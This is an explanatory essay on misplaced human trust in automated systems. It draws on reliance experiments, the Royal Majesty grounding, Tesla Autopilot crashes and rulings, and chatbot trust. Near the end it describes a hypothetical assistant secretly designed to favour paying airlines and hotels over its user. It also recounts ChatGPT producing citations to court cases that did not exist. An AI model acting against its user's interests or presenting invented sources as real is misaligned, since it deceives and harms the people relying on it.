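Even a clinician who gets some feedback may miss the problem unless she counts children separately. In the earlier example, the aid made 45 errors on 900 adults and 30 on 100 children. If she learns the outcome of one case in ten, she will hear about 100 cases, with seven or eight errors among them, where she expected five. An aid that was right 95% of the time would make seven or more errors in 100 cases nearly one time in four, so the total gives her little reason to worry. But about three of the errors will come from just ten children, and a 95% aid would make three or more errors in ten cases only about one time in ninety.

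### Reliance on unfamiliar data

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, deliberately created such shifts in three tasks. Two tasks used American records of criminal defendants. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, people read a short online biography and chose the writer's profession from a list of five.

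The researchers trained the models for the first two tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters. They recruited 1,296 people for each task and gave each person ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, the latter being younger defendants or shorter biographies. Some participants saw the model's predictions and others didn't. People and models working alone did as follows:

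| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people who had the model's help did worse than the model alone in every task. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people with help still didn't reliably beat the model, even on young defendants, where the model was only slightly better than a coin toss. Noticing that these defendants were outside the model's scope might not have helped them much, since people working alone were also hardly better than a coin toss.

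Liu and colleagues also measured how often people's predictions matched the model's. With defendants, people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases and went along with fewer of its mistakes. But with biographies, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases.

The drop in agreement about defendants could mean that people sensed something was wrong, but part of it could occur without anyone noticing anything. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the model even for participants who never saw its predictions. When a person and a model answer a yes-or-no question independently, they will agree less often if both become less accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, the accuracy figures for the first task would imply agreement on 54% of familiar cases and 51% of unfamiliar ones.

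The biographies show that a model's limits can fall where people wouldn't expect them. The short ones were harder for the model but easier for people, who got 68.4% of them right without help, compared with 63.5% of the longer ones. A reader who judged the model's chances by how hard a biography seemed, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did with mathematics problems, would have trusted the model more on the short ones, where it was weaker.

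Lai and colleagues describe a similar result from Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2021), in which people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar and the model performed worse. Their one-sentence summary gives no effect size, so it is evidence only for the direction of the effect. That direction matches the biography results and contradicts the defendant results, although relying on a model and agreeing with it may not be the same measure. These results don't show that people generally trust models more outside their scope, but we can't count on people to become more careful there.

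Showing people more of the model's workings didn't solve the problem. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants could change a defendant's details, including age, and watch the prediction change. In both tasks about defendants, they were more likely to find the model's help useful, but their accuracy didn't improve. Age separated familiar defendants from unfamiliar ones, but seeing how a prediction changes with age doesn't show how much data supports it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found that people who could see inside a simple model were less able to detect and correct its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

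### Accuracy on paper and in use

People who can't tell where a system's scope ends may rely on an accuracy figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomized experiments with laypeople on stated accuracy, which is how well a model did on data set aside for testing, and observed accuracy, which is how well people see it do in practice. Both affected people's trust, measured by what they reported and by how often they changed a prediction to match the model's. The effect of stated accuracy could also depend on observed accuracy.

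Experience can correct a misleading claim for someone who stays in one context. This is less encouraging for the clinician, because both of her figures come almost entirely from adults.

People don't always respond to accuracy, though. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021), participants forecast stock prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast. On average, they relied on a good algorithm and a poor one to a similar degree. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand, but didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

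### Agreement instead of feedback

Even without figures, people can compare the model's prediction with their own opinion. Lu and Yin tested this by asking people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer.

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, 301 participants began with 20 cases on which, according to a pilot study, people feel confident. The researchers gave each participant one of three models, which agreed with most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right 70% of the time, but participants never learned who had been right. They then judged ten cases on which people feel unsure, where all three models gave identical advice.

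Participants gave up their own answer for the model's more often if their model had agreed with them the most than if it had agreed the least, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those whose model had agreed the most also thought it was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, and they followed it more even when it was wrong.

A person's agreement with a model is a reasonable substitute for feedback if the person is usually right and makes different mistakes from the model. Otherwise, agreement can mislead. A clinician with little experience with children may mistake a growth plate for a fracture. If a diagnostic aid makes the same mistake, she will take its answer as confirmation and trust it more with the next child. If the aid could tell growth plates from fractures, its answers would keep conflicting with hers, and she might stop using it.

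In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on the first 20 cases. The figure affected how much people relied on the model afterwards, while their earlier agreement with it no longer had a clear effect. Lu and Yin warn that people given such a figure may overlook what they could learn from agreeing or disagreeing with the model. The design also raises a problem about context, because the figure came from cases people felt sure about, but they applied it to cases they felt unsure about, where every group received the same advice.

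A third experiment suggests that people pay attention to which cases a model disagrees with them on, as well as how often it disagrees. When a model had mostly agreed with participants on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if it had also contradicted them on some of those cases. Lu and Yin suspect that confident people see such disagreements as obvious mistakes. If so, users would become suspicious of a system only after it failed in a way they were competent to recognize.

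The evidence on language models is less direct, because the 2026 experiments by Biswas and colleagues and by Rismani and colleagues didn't test a change of context. A direct test would move people from questions a current language model handles well to ones it handles badly, without telling them, and measure when their reliance fell. The older results may apply only partly to language models, because Liu and colleagues used simple models that chose from a few labels, whereas a language model's wording can give people clues or reassure them.

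### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

A system can also move outside its working range while the person's task stays the same. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage.

The ship left at about noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the position from the satellite receiver (GPS) with the one from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile.

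About twenty minutes later, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its heading. This method doesn't correct for wind and current, and a wind from the east-northeast was pushing the ship off course.

The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high to show that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot wasn't programmed to check for that mark. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot was designed to sound an alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoning position, but it was now comparing one dead-reckoning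 estimate with another.

The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. It had sailed without satellite positions for about 33 and a half hours, longer than the 24 hours in Lee and See's account. (One passage in the NTSB's report puts the departure at 14:00, which would make it two hours less, but the harbour pilot had already left the ship by about 12:30.)

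All the watch officers testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them before, but hadn't noticed them on this voyage. Their mistake was therefore about whether the receiver had a satellite signal, not about what it could do without one. Their trust stayed the same when the receiver's capability changed, which is a failure of what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

The officers did look for confirmation, but much of what they checked depended on the same wrong position. They plotted that position on the chart every hour, and the radar displayed a map based on it. When the chief officer expected to pass the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, he saw an object in the right place on the radar and took it for the buoy, although glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly. The captain asked about the buoy three times and was eventually told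 that the ship had passed it. Nobody told him that the chief officer had identified it by radar alone.

Later signs were harder to dismiss. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar hadn't picked the buoy up. He testified after the accident and had reason to defend himself, but his account suggests that he relied on the GPS to explain the missing buoy instead of treating the missing buoy as a reason to doubt the GPS.

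The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also the shipping company's training, the design of the bridge equipment and the procedures for using it. None of the four officers it describes had served on a ship with such an integrated bridge before. The NTSB also concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared positions from independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they differed. The ship already had an independent receiver, the Loran-C. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of only about a mile, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship must have been by then. The second officer said he regarded the Loran-C as a backup and didn't use it to check the GPS. After the grounding, the captain had both checked, and the Loran-C showed the ship's actual position.

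## What happened when drivers used assistance systems outside their design conditions?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were using a navigation system for its intended purpose, but drivers sometimes use a car's assistance system on roads that its manual excludes. US investigators have examined fatal crasheses in which drivers did this. These crashes are unusually well documented because the cars logged much of what their drivers did second by second, but it is much harder to establish what the drivers believed.

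### Assisting a driver and driving

An automated driving function's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate. These can include road type, location, weather, light, speed range and the state of the lane markings. For example, if a system can't detect vehicles crossing its path, its makers might limit the domain to motorways, where nothing should cross.

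SAE International, which sets engineering standards, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, summarizes them in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). A Level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when necessary. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road, although at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no driver in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

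On a clear motorway, a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car can feel much the same to the driver, because both stay in their lane and keep their distance from other cars. The difference appears when something happens that the Level 2 system can't detect, and by then the driver may have only seconds to react.

A driver can be wrong about where a Level 2 system works or about how much of the driving it does there. Someone might know that the system is only for motorways and still believe they can stop watching the road once they are on one. Tesla's manual for its Level 2 system, Autopilot, limited automatic steering to "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". This wording makes an attentive driver a condition of use, so using Autopilot on a motorway with nobody watching is as far outside its designed scope as using it at a crossroads.

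### What the manual excluded and the car allowed

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how Autopilot worked on a 2015 Tesla Model S. Autopilot combined cruise control, which slowed the car for traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the car enforced, from soft constraints, which were only instructions to the driver.

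Autopilot's hard constraints included a fastened seat belt and lane markings that the car could detect. If Autopilot couldn't determine the speed limit, it limited the car to 45 mph. If the driver ignored a series of warnings to hold the wheel, it slowed the car to a stop.

According to the manual, drivers were not to use the cruise control on city streets, or in constantly changing traffic with cyclists and pedestrians, but the software did not prevent them from doing so.

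The car had enough information to enforce the rule, because it used satellite positioning, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs to work out what kind of road it was on. The software sorted roads into "preferred" and "non-preferred", but more loosely than the manual did. On a non-preferred road, such as a two-lane road with no central divider, the car would go only 5 mph over the limit. A four-lane road with a median was preferred even if other vehicles could cross the road, and Autopilot would run at up to 90 mph on one such road.

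The manual wasn't entirely clear either. A driver who read that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads" could reasonably think it included any road with "Highway" in its name. On another page, Tesla narrowed this to roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Both statements were in a ten-page section with 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

The stated scope was therefore inconsistent, like that of the translator whose leaflet and advertisement contradicted each other. A driver could also infer the scope from the car itself. If a function works when he switches it on, he has some reason to think he is on the right kind of road.

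### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving his Model S on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The road has two lanes in each direction, separated by a wide grass median that vehicles can cross at junctions and driveways. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the speed limit, and went underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed him.

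Autopilot and the car's emergency braking performed as Tesla had designed them. They could respond to a slower or stopped vehicle ahead in the same lane, but not to one crossing the road. The car's log contains no sign that it detected the truck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked about a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking. None said that its systems up to the 2016 model year were meant to brake for crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

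The driver could have seen the truck for up to about ten seconds before the crash, but he didn't brake or steer. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, partly on a two-lane road with no central divider. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It had displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, followed by a chime on six of them, and he had always responded before the warnings escalated further. His last action, nearly two minutes before the crash, was to set the speed to 74 mph.

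The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards.

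Tesla changed the software in September 2016, before the NTSB finished its report. Hands-off warnings now came sooner, and after three of them Autosteer became unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The timing of the warnings now depended on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate markings. On a preferred road at more than 45 mph, they could keep their hands off the wheel for two or three minutes before the first warning. Under a United Nations regulation due to take effect in 2018, the first warning had to come after 15 seconds.

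### Delray Beach, 2019

Nearly three years later, a very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (January 2020) describes how a truck left a farm in Delray Beach just before dawn on 1 March 2019, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and began to cross US Highway 441. A 50-year-old man driving to work in a Tesla Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph, where the speed limit was 55 mph.

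The highway had two lanes in each direction and a median. Thirty-four roads and private driveways joined it along the five miles around the crash site. By this time, Tesla's manual described Autopilot as intended for limited-access highways with no cross traffic and clear lane markings. It ruled out city streets with constantly changing traffic, winding roads with sharp curves, and weather with poor visibility. The NTSB considered the road "clearly outside" the operational design domain, yet the car let the driver turn on Autopilot there.

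As in the Williston crash, Tesla hadn't designed the car's collision warning or emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. The company told investigators that the vision system hadn't consistently tracked the truck as an object or a threat.

The driver had used Autopilot for much less time than the man at Williston. He switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, so the full system was active for 9.9 seconds, or about 300 metres. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds, so he never received one.

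The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance. But this time it said that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its design conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits had also contributed. The other five manufacturers had replied acceptably to the 2017 recommendation about limits, but Tesla hadn't officially replied. NHTSA had told the NTSB that it had no plans for such a check, but would act if it found a trend in safety defects or a system that didn't perform as designed. That would do little to prevent another crash like the one in Williston, where the system had performed as designed.

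During the investigation of a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Tesla said that limits on the design domain don't apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on roads with or without a median, as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

This argument has some logic, since a driver who is watching the road properly will brake for the truck whether or not the car detects it. But it is hard to reconcile with a manual that describes the system as being for roads without cross traffic. Tesla was also letting each driver's believed scope decide where the system ran, even though the driver knows least about what it can detect. And the argument depends on the driver's attention, which is a weak safeguard because, as the NTSB pointed out, people are poor at monitoring automation for long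 periods.

### Mistaken belief or distraction?

In both reports, "overreliance" is an inference from what the driver did. For Williston, the NTSB wrote that the driver was either unaware of the manual's guidance or ignored it. It then concluded that his use of Autopilot indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations". That follows only if he was unaware of the guidance. The NTSB also said it couldn't determine why he was inattentive.

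The seven messages are good evidence that he knew he was supposed to hold the wheel. He responded to each one and then took his hands away again, so he probably thought the rule was unnecessary or a nuisance. But the messages were about his hands, and neither their wording nor their timing depended on the road, so they are weak evidence of whether he thought Autopilot was meant for US-27A or would brake for a crossing truck. Autopilot had detected a vehicle ahead seven times on that trip. If it slowed for them smoothly, he may have concluded that it could handle trucks in general. That is a guess, but it would be a mistake about scope, like the clinician's when her results with adults misled her about children.

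He may also have understood the limits and taken a risk. He had eight speeding violations in about five years and was speeding when he died. He may have been distracted too. His phone records show no call or text near the time of the crash, but the phone and one of his laptops were too badly damaged for investigators to rule them out completely as distractions. They found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or other drugs.

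The evidence of a mistaken belief is weaker still at Delray Beach. The driver had researched Teslas for several years before buying one, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. He took the same route every day, so he must have known that it had junctions. If he was wrong about anything, it was what Autopilot could detect, but 7.7 seconds without a hand on the wheel is hardly enough to show that he was. The NTSB regards steering-wheel sensors as a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A driver can also watch the road with his hands off the wheel. This driver didn't react to a truck in plain view, so he was very probably not looking, but he might have looked away for a few seconds in any car.

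A distracted driver may have looked away because he mistakenly believed that the car would cope. The NTSB's report on the Mountain View crash treats driver distraction and the operational design domain as separate safety issues. That is sensible, because a fix for one may not help with the other. For example, a camera that detects when a driver looks away will not warn him that the system wasn't designed for the road he is on.

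Studies of ordinary driving also leave it unclear whether overconfidence in the system explains drivers' behavior. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe an earlier trial in which volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks. Later in the trial, they were more likely to take their eyes off the road or their hands off the wheel with the Level 2 system on than when driving manually. This could mean that good experiences had made them overconfident. But the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found that drivers did more secondary tasks as they got used to a car, apparently whether or not the automation was on. They may simply have become more comfortable multitasking in a car they knew.

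A driver can also understand a system in general but misread what it is doing at a given moment. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Half received a brief introduction to the symbols on the display. Most of those without the introduction struggled to tell when lane centring was inactive. The introduction helped with that, but many who received it still couldn't explain why the system had stopped steering. Most people in both groups had trouble understanding what was happening when the system didn't detect a car ahead because the car was out of range.

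### An experiment on product names

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers' beliefs about Level 2 systems. The survey covered five system names then on the market: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, so about 800 people answered questions about each name. Interviewers didn't mention the makes of car or give any other information about the systems.

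Of the people who heard the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. People were also more likely to think that each of the other activities in the survey, including reading a book and texting, would be safe with Autopilot than with any other name. For napping, 6% thought it would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names.

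Because names were assigned at random, differences between the groups of respondents are very unlikely to explain the result. The robot experiment with the emergency-guide sign couldn't provide direct evidence of this kind. But Autopilot was already famous in 2018, and some respondents must have recognized it, so the survey measured the effect of the word together with whatever people had heard about Tesla. Few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so the survey also can't show how long the effect of a name lasts once someone has used such a system.

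A name can also make people expect too little. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet at most a third of respondents thought this would be safe. Respondents answered questions about what a driver could do while a system was on, not where he could use it. Their answers show that a name can affect people's ideas about supervision, but not whether anyone thought Autopilot could handle a road with junctions.

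### What regular users believe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed owners who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise (200 people), Nissan's ProPILOT Assist (202) or Tesla's Autopilot (202). They responded by phone or online between January and November 2021.

When asked whether they ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without supervision, 53% of Super Cruise users said yes, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. None of the three systems can replace the driver. If these users believed that the car could manage unsupervised, they were wrong on any road, including the motorways where the systems are supposed to work.

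The survey also covered what people did at least sometimes while driving, with the system on and with it off.

| Activity | Super Cruise, on / off | ProPILOT Assist, on / off | Autopilot, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting on a phone | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
| Taking both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44% / 5% | 15% / 8% | 40% / 14% |
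| Sleeping | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 10% / 6% |

The figures with the system off show roughly how distracted the same people would be anyway. 18% of Autopilot users admitted to texting while driving unaided, so automation can't be the whole reason 44% did so with it on. The increase is better evidence than the 44% alone that people expect the car to compensate for their inattention, though some of the increase may be reasonable. Super Cruise users are allowed to take their hands off the wheel in certain conditions, so many of the 44% may only have been doing what the system permits.

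These are self-reports, and some are hard to take literally. If 6% of Autopilot users slept at the wheel at least sometimes with the system off, more of them would presumably have died in crashes. Some may have meant that they were drowsy, or may have answered carelessly. Some people are also comfortable with known risks, so drivers who are comfortable letting the car drive itself don't necessarily believe that it can.

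IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) suggests that design and marketing contributed to the differences between the groups. Television advertisements for Super Cruise, for example, showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the owners were not randomly assigned to their cars. About 70% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, compared with 52% of ProPILOT Assist users. A quarter of Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4% of Super Cruise users.

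The two IIHS studies also ranked the products differently. Autopilot was the most misleading name in the survey where most people hadn't used such systems, but among regular users, Super Cruise had the most who were comfortable not supervising it. Drivers may base their expectations more on being allowed to take their hands off the wheel than on a system's name. This is only a possibility, because the surveys asked different questions of different people.

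### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known lawsuit over Autopilot concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo had got out of the Chevrolet and were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

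In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame and asked for the verdict to be overturned. The judge refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it.

Tesla has appealed the verdict. A manufacturers' association told the appeal court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In the most recent filing, in November, Tesla asked the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not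 a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Both sides can accept that McGee was looking for his phone. What Tesla had told him about Autopilot matters a great deal if he bent down because he believed it would stop the car, and much less if he would have done so in any car. The jury's figure of 33% doesn't show which is true, because jurors weighed Autopilot's alleged defects as well as Tesla's claims about it.

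In February 2023 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine blocking part of an interstate in California, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the judge in the resulting lawsuit called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward, but dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts. Tesla settled in September 2026, before trial, on undisclosed terms. A rule restricting Autopilot to limited-access roads would not have prevented this crash, because interstates are limited-access roads.

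### California's case over two names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. According to the DMV's statement in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, the case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a sentence on Tesla's website describing a system that could make journeys "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV pointed out that the cars couldn't drive themselves then and still can't.

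Tesla argued that the DMV had taken isolated statements out of context and ignored Tesla's repeated warnings to drivers to stay attentive. According to Jacobs in *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing*, the company also claimed that the constitution protected its marketing as free speech. The DMV's director said he only wanted Tesla to brand its cars properly, as it had in other markets.

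After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge concluded that the use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, putting the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" (some news reports said 90). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so there would be no suspension.

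Tesla also went to court that month to have the decision reversed and regain the right to use both names. The company wrote that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the DMV's complaint. A buyer can read Tesla's warning that the car isn't autonomous and also read on Tesla's website that the driver doesn't need to do anything. Which statement he believes may depend on which he saw first, or on what the car does when he tries it. The warning is also too general to correct a mistaken belief about what the car can do on particular roads. A driver who accepts that his car isn't autonomous may still expect it to brake for a truck crossing in front of him.

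But a misleading advertisement doesn't show that a particular driver was misled. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that buyers could not sue Tesla as a group for allegedly deceiving them into thinking its cars could fully drive themselves. There was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The DMV could act on what Tesla had published, but claims about what buyers believed depend on what each of them had read.

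### Did drivers behave differently afterwards?

California's decision changed what Tesla calls its products, but that doesn't show that anyone drives more carefully. Existing owners formed their expectations under the old names and have since had plenty of experience with the cars. Teoh's results suggest that a new name could lower the expectations of people who haven't used the system, but the study didn't observe anyone's driving.

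There is slightly more evidence about changes to the software. Tesla's 2016 update made warnings more frequent, but a driver still died at Delray Beach in much the same way as another had at Williston. One crash doesn't prove that the update failed, since it may have prevented others. But the Delray Beach driver crashed within ten seconds of switching Autosteer on, so a warning that came after 25 seconds could not have helped him. Restricting Autopilot by road type would have kept it off at both places. The drivers would then have had to steer, though they might still not have watched the road.

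In 2023 NHTSA ordered a recall of nearly 2 million Teslas because the company's driver-assistance tools didn't do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla responded with another software update. Jacobs reported in December 2025 that NHTSA was still investigating whether the update had worked.

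## What does misplaced trust look like with chatbots and agents that have no fixed task?

Tesla's manual specified the kind of road that Autopilot was for. A chatbot's developer can't name an equivalent setting, because people use the same chatbot to draft a eulogy, ask about a rash and find out whether a landlord can keep their deposit. Some models also work as *agents*, which can send emails, run programs or spend money for the user. People can still be wrong about what these systems are for, but it is much harder to say what they are for.

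### Attempting, testing and permitting

A chatbot can attempt almost any typed request, but its developer tests it on far fewer tasks, such as exam questions and programming problems. The terms of use permit or forbid uses for reasons that may have little to do with how well the chatbot performs, such as the user's age or the company's legal liability.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a court decision about deposits. The chatbot will probably cite one, but the tenant can't tell from the chatbot's test results or terms of use whether the decision exists. The developer may have tested the chatbot on law exams, where candidates have to apply the law but seldom have to say where a decision was published. The terms may allow legal questions as long as users check the answers.

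Chatbots mostly refuse requests that are dangerous or forbidden, and will often attempt tasks they do badly. A user who has seen a few refusals could easily but mistakenly assume that the chatbot would also refuse a task beyond its ability.

Developers can't solve this just by testing more. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, point out that some abilities may appear abruptly as models grow, although researchers dispute how often this happens, and that some behaviours stay unknown until someone gives the model an unusual input. Developers also struggle to predict what people will ask for until many people are using the system. The model's developer and the company that turns it into a product may also be different, so the tenant might be using a housing-advice service whose owner has tested very little and assumes that the developer did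 the rest.

### Trust in ability and trust in loyalty

Manzini and colleagues, all of whom worked for Google, distinguish two kinds of trust in assistants. *Competence trust* is the belief that the assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do. *Alignment trust* is the belief that it serves the user's interests and values. People can hold either belief about the assistant or about its developer.

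| | About the assistant | About the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It can do what I expect of it | They know how to build and check such a thing |
| Alignment | It acts in my interests | They want to build something that does |

In one of their examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. She may be right that it can find flights, but she is mistaken about whose interests it serves. Like a mistake about competence, this mistake may apply only to some tasks, because the same assistant could be impartial when she asks it to explain a poem.

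Users can also misjudge an assistant's alignment because of the role it seems to fill. Manzini and colleagues suggest that someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may expect it to be committed to their health, as a doctor is professionally required to be. But if its developers had tuned it on a Reddit forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms, its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe, and the user would then be wrong about its competence as well.

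This philosophical account reports no experiment, so it can't show how common either mistake is. But it explains why a test score isn't enough to decide whether to trust an assistant. The score measures competence at certain tasks, and a user who hands over her bank details relies on much more than that competence.

### A lawyer's "super search engine"

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the limit. The federal judge, Castel (2023), describes what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

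Schwartz had been a litigator for about 30 years and said he had always practiced in state courts. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine".

Carson and colleagues explain that a language model predicts one word after another from a mathematical summary of its training texts and doesn't retrieve the texts themselves. They refer to a comparison of chatbots in which 30% to 90% of the citations of scientific papers contained errors, and some of the papers didn't exist.

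A search engine may miss a case or return an irrelevant one, but if no case matches, it returns nothing, and a lawyer can learn something from that. ChatGPT, as it then worked, would instead return text that looked like a case. Because Schwartz took ChatGPT for a search engine, he also misjudged how it could fail.

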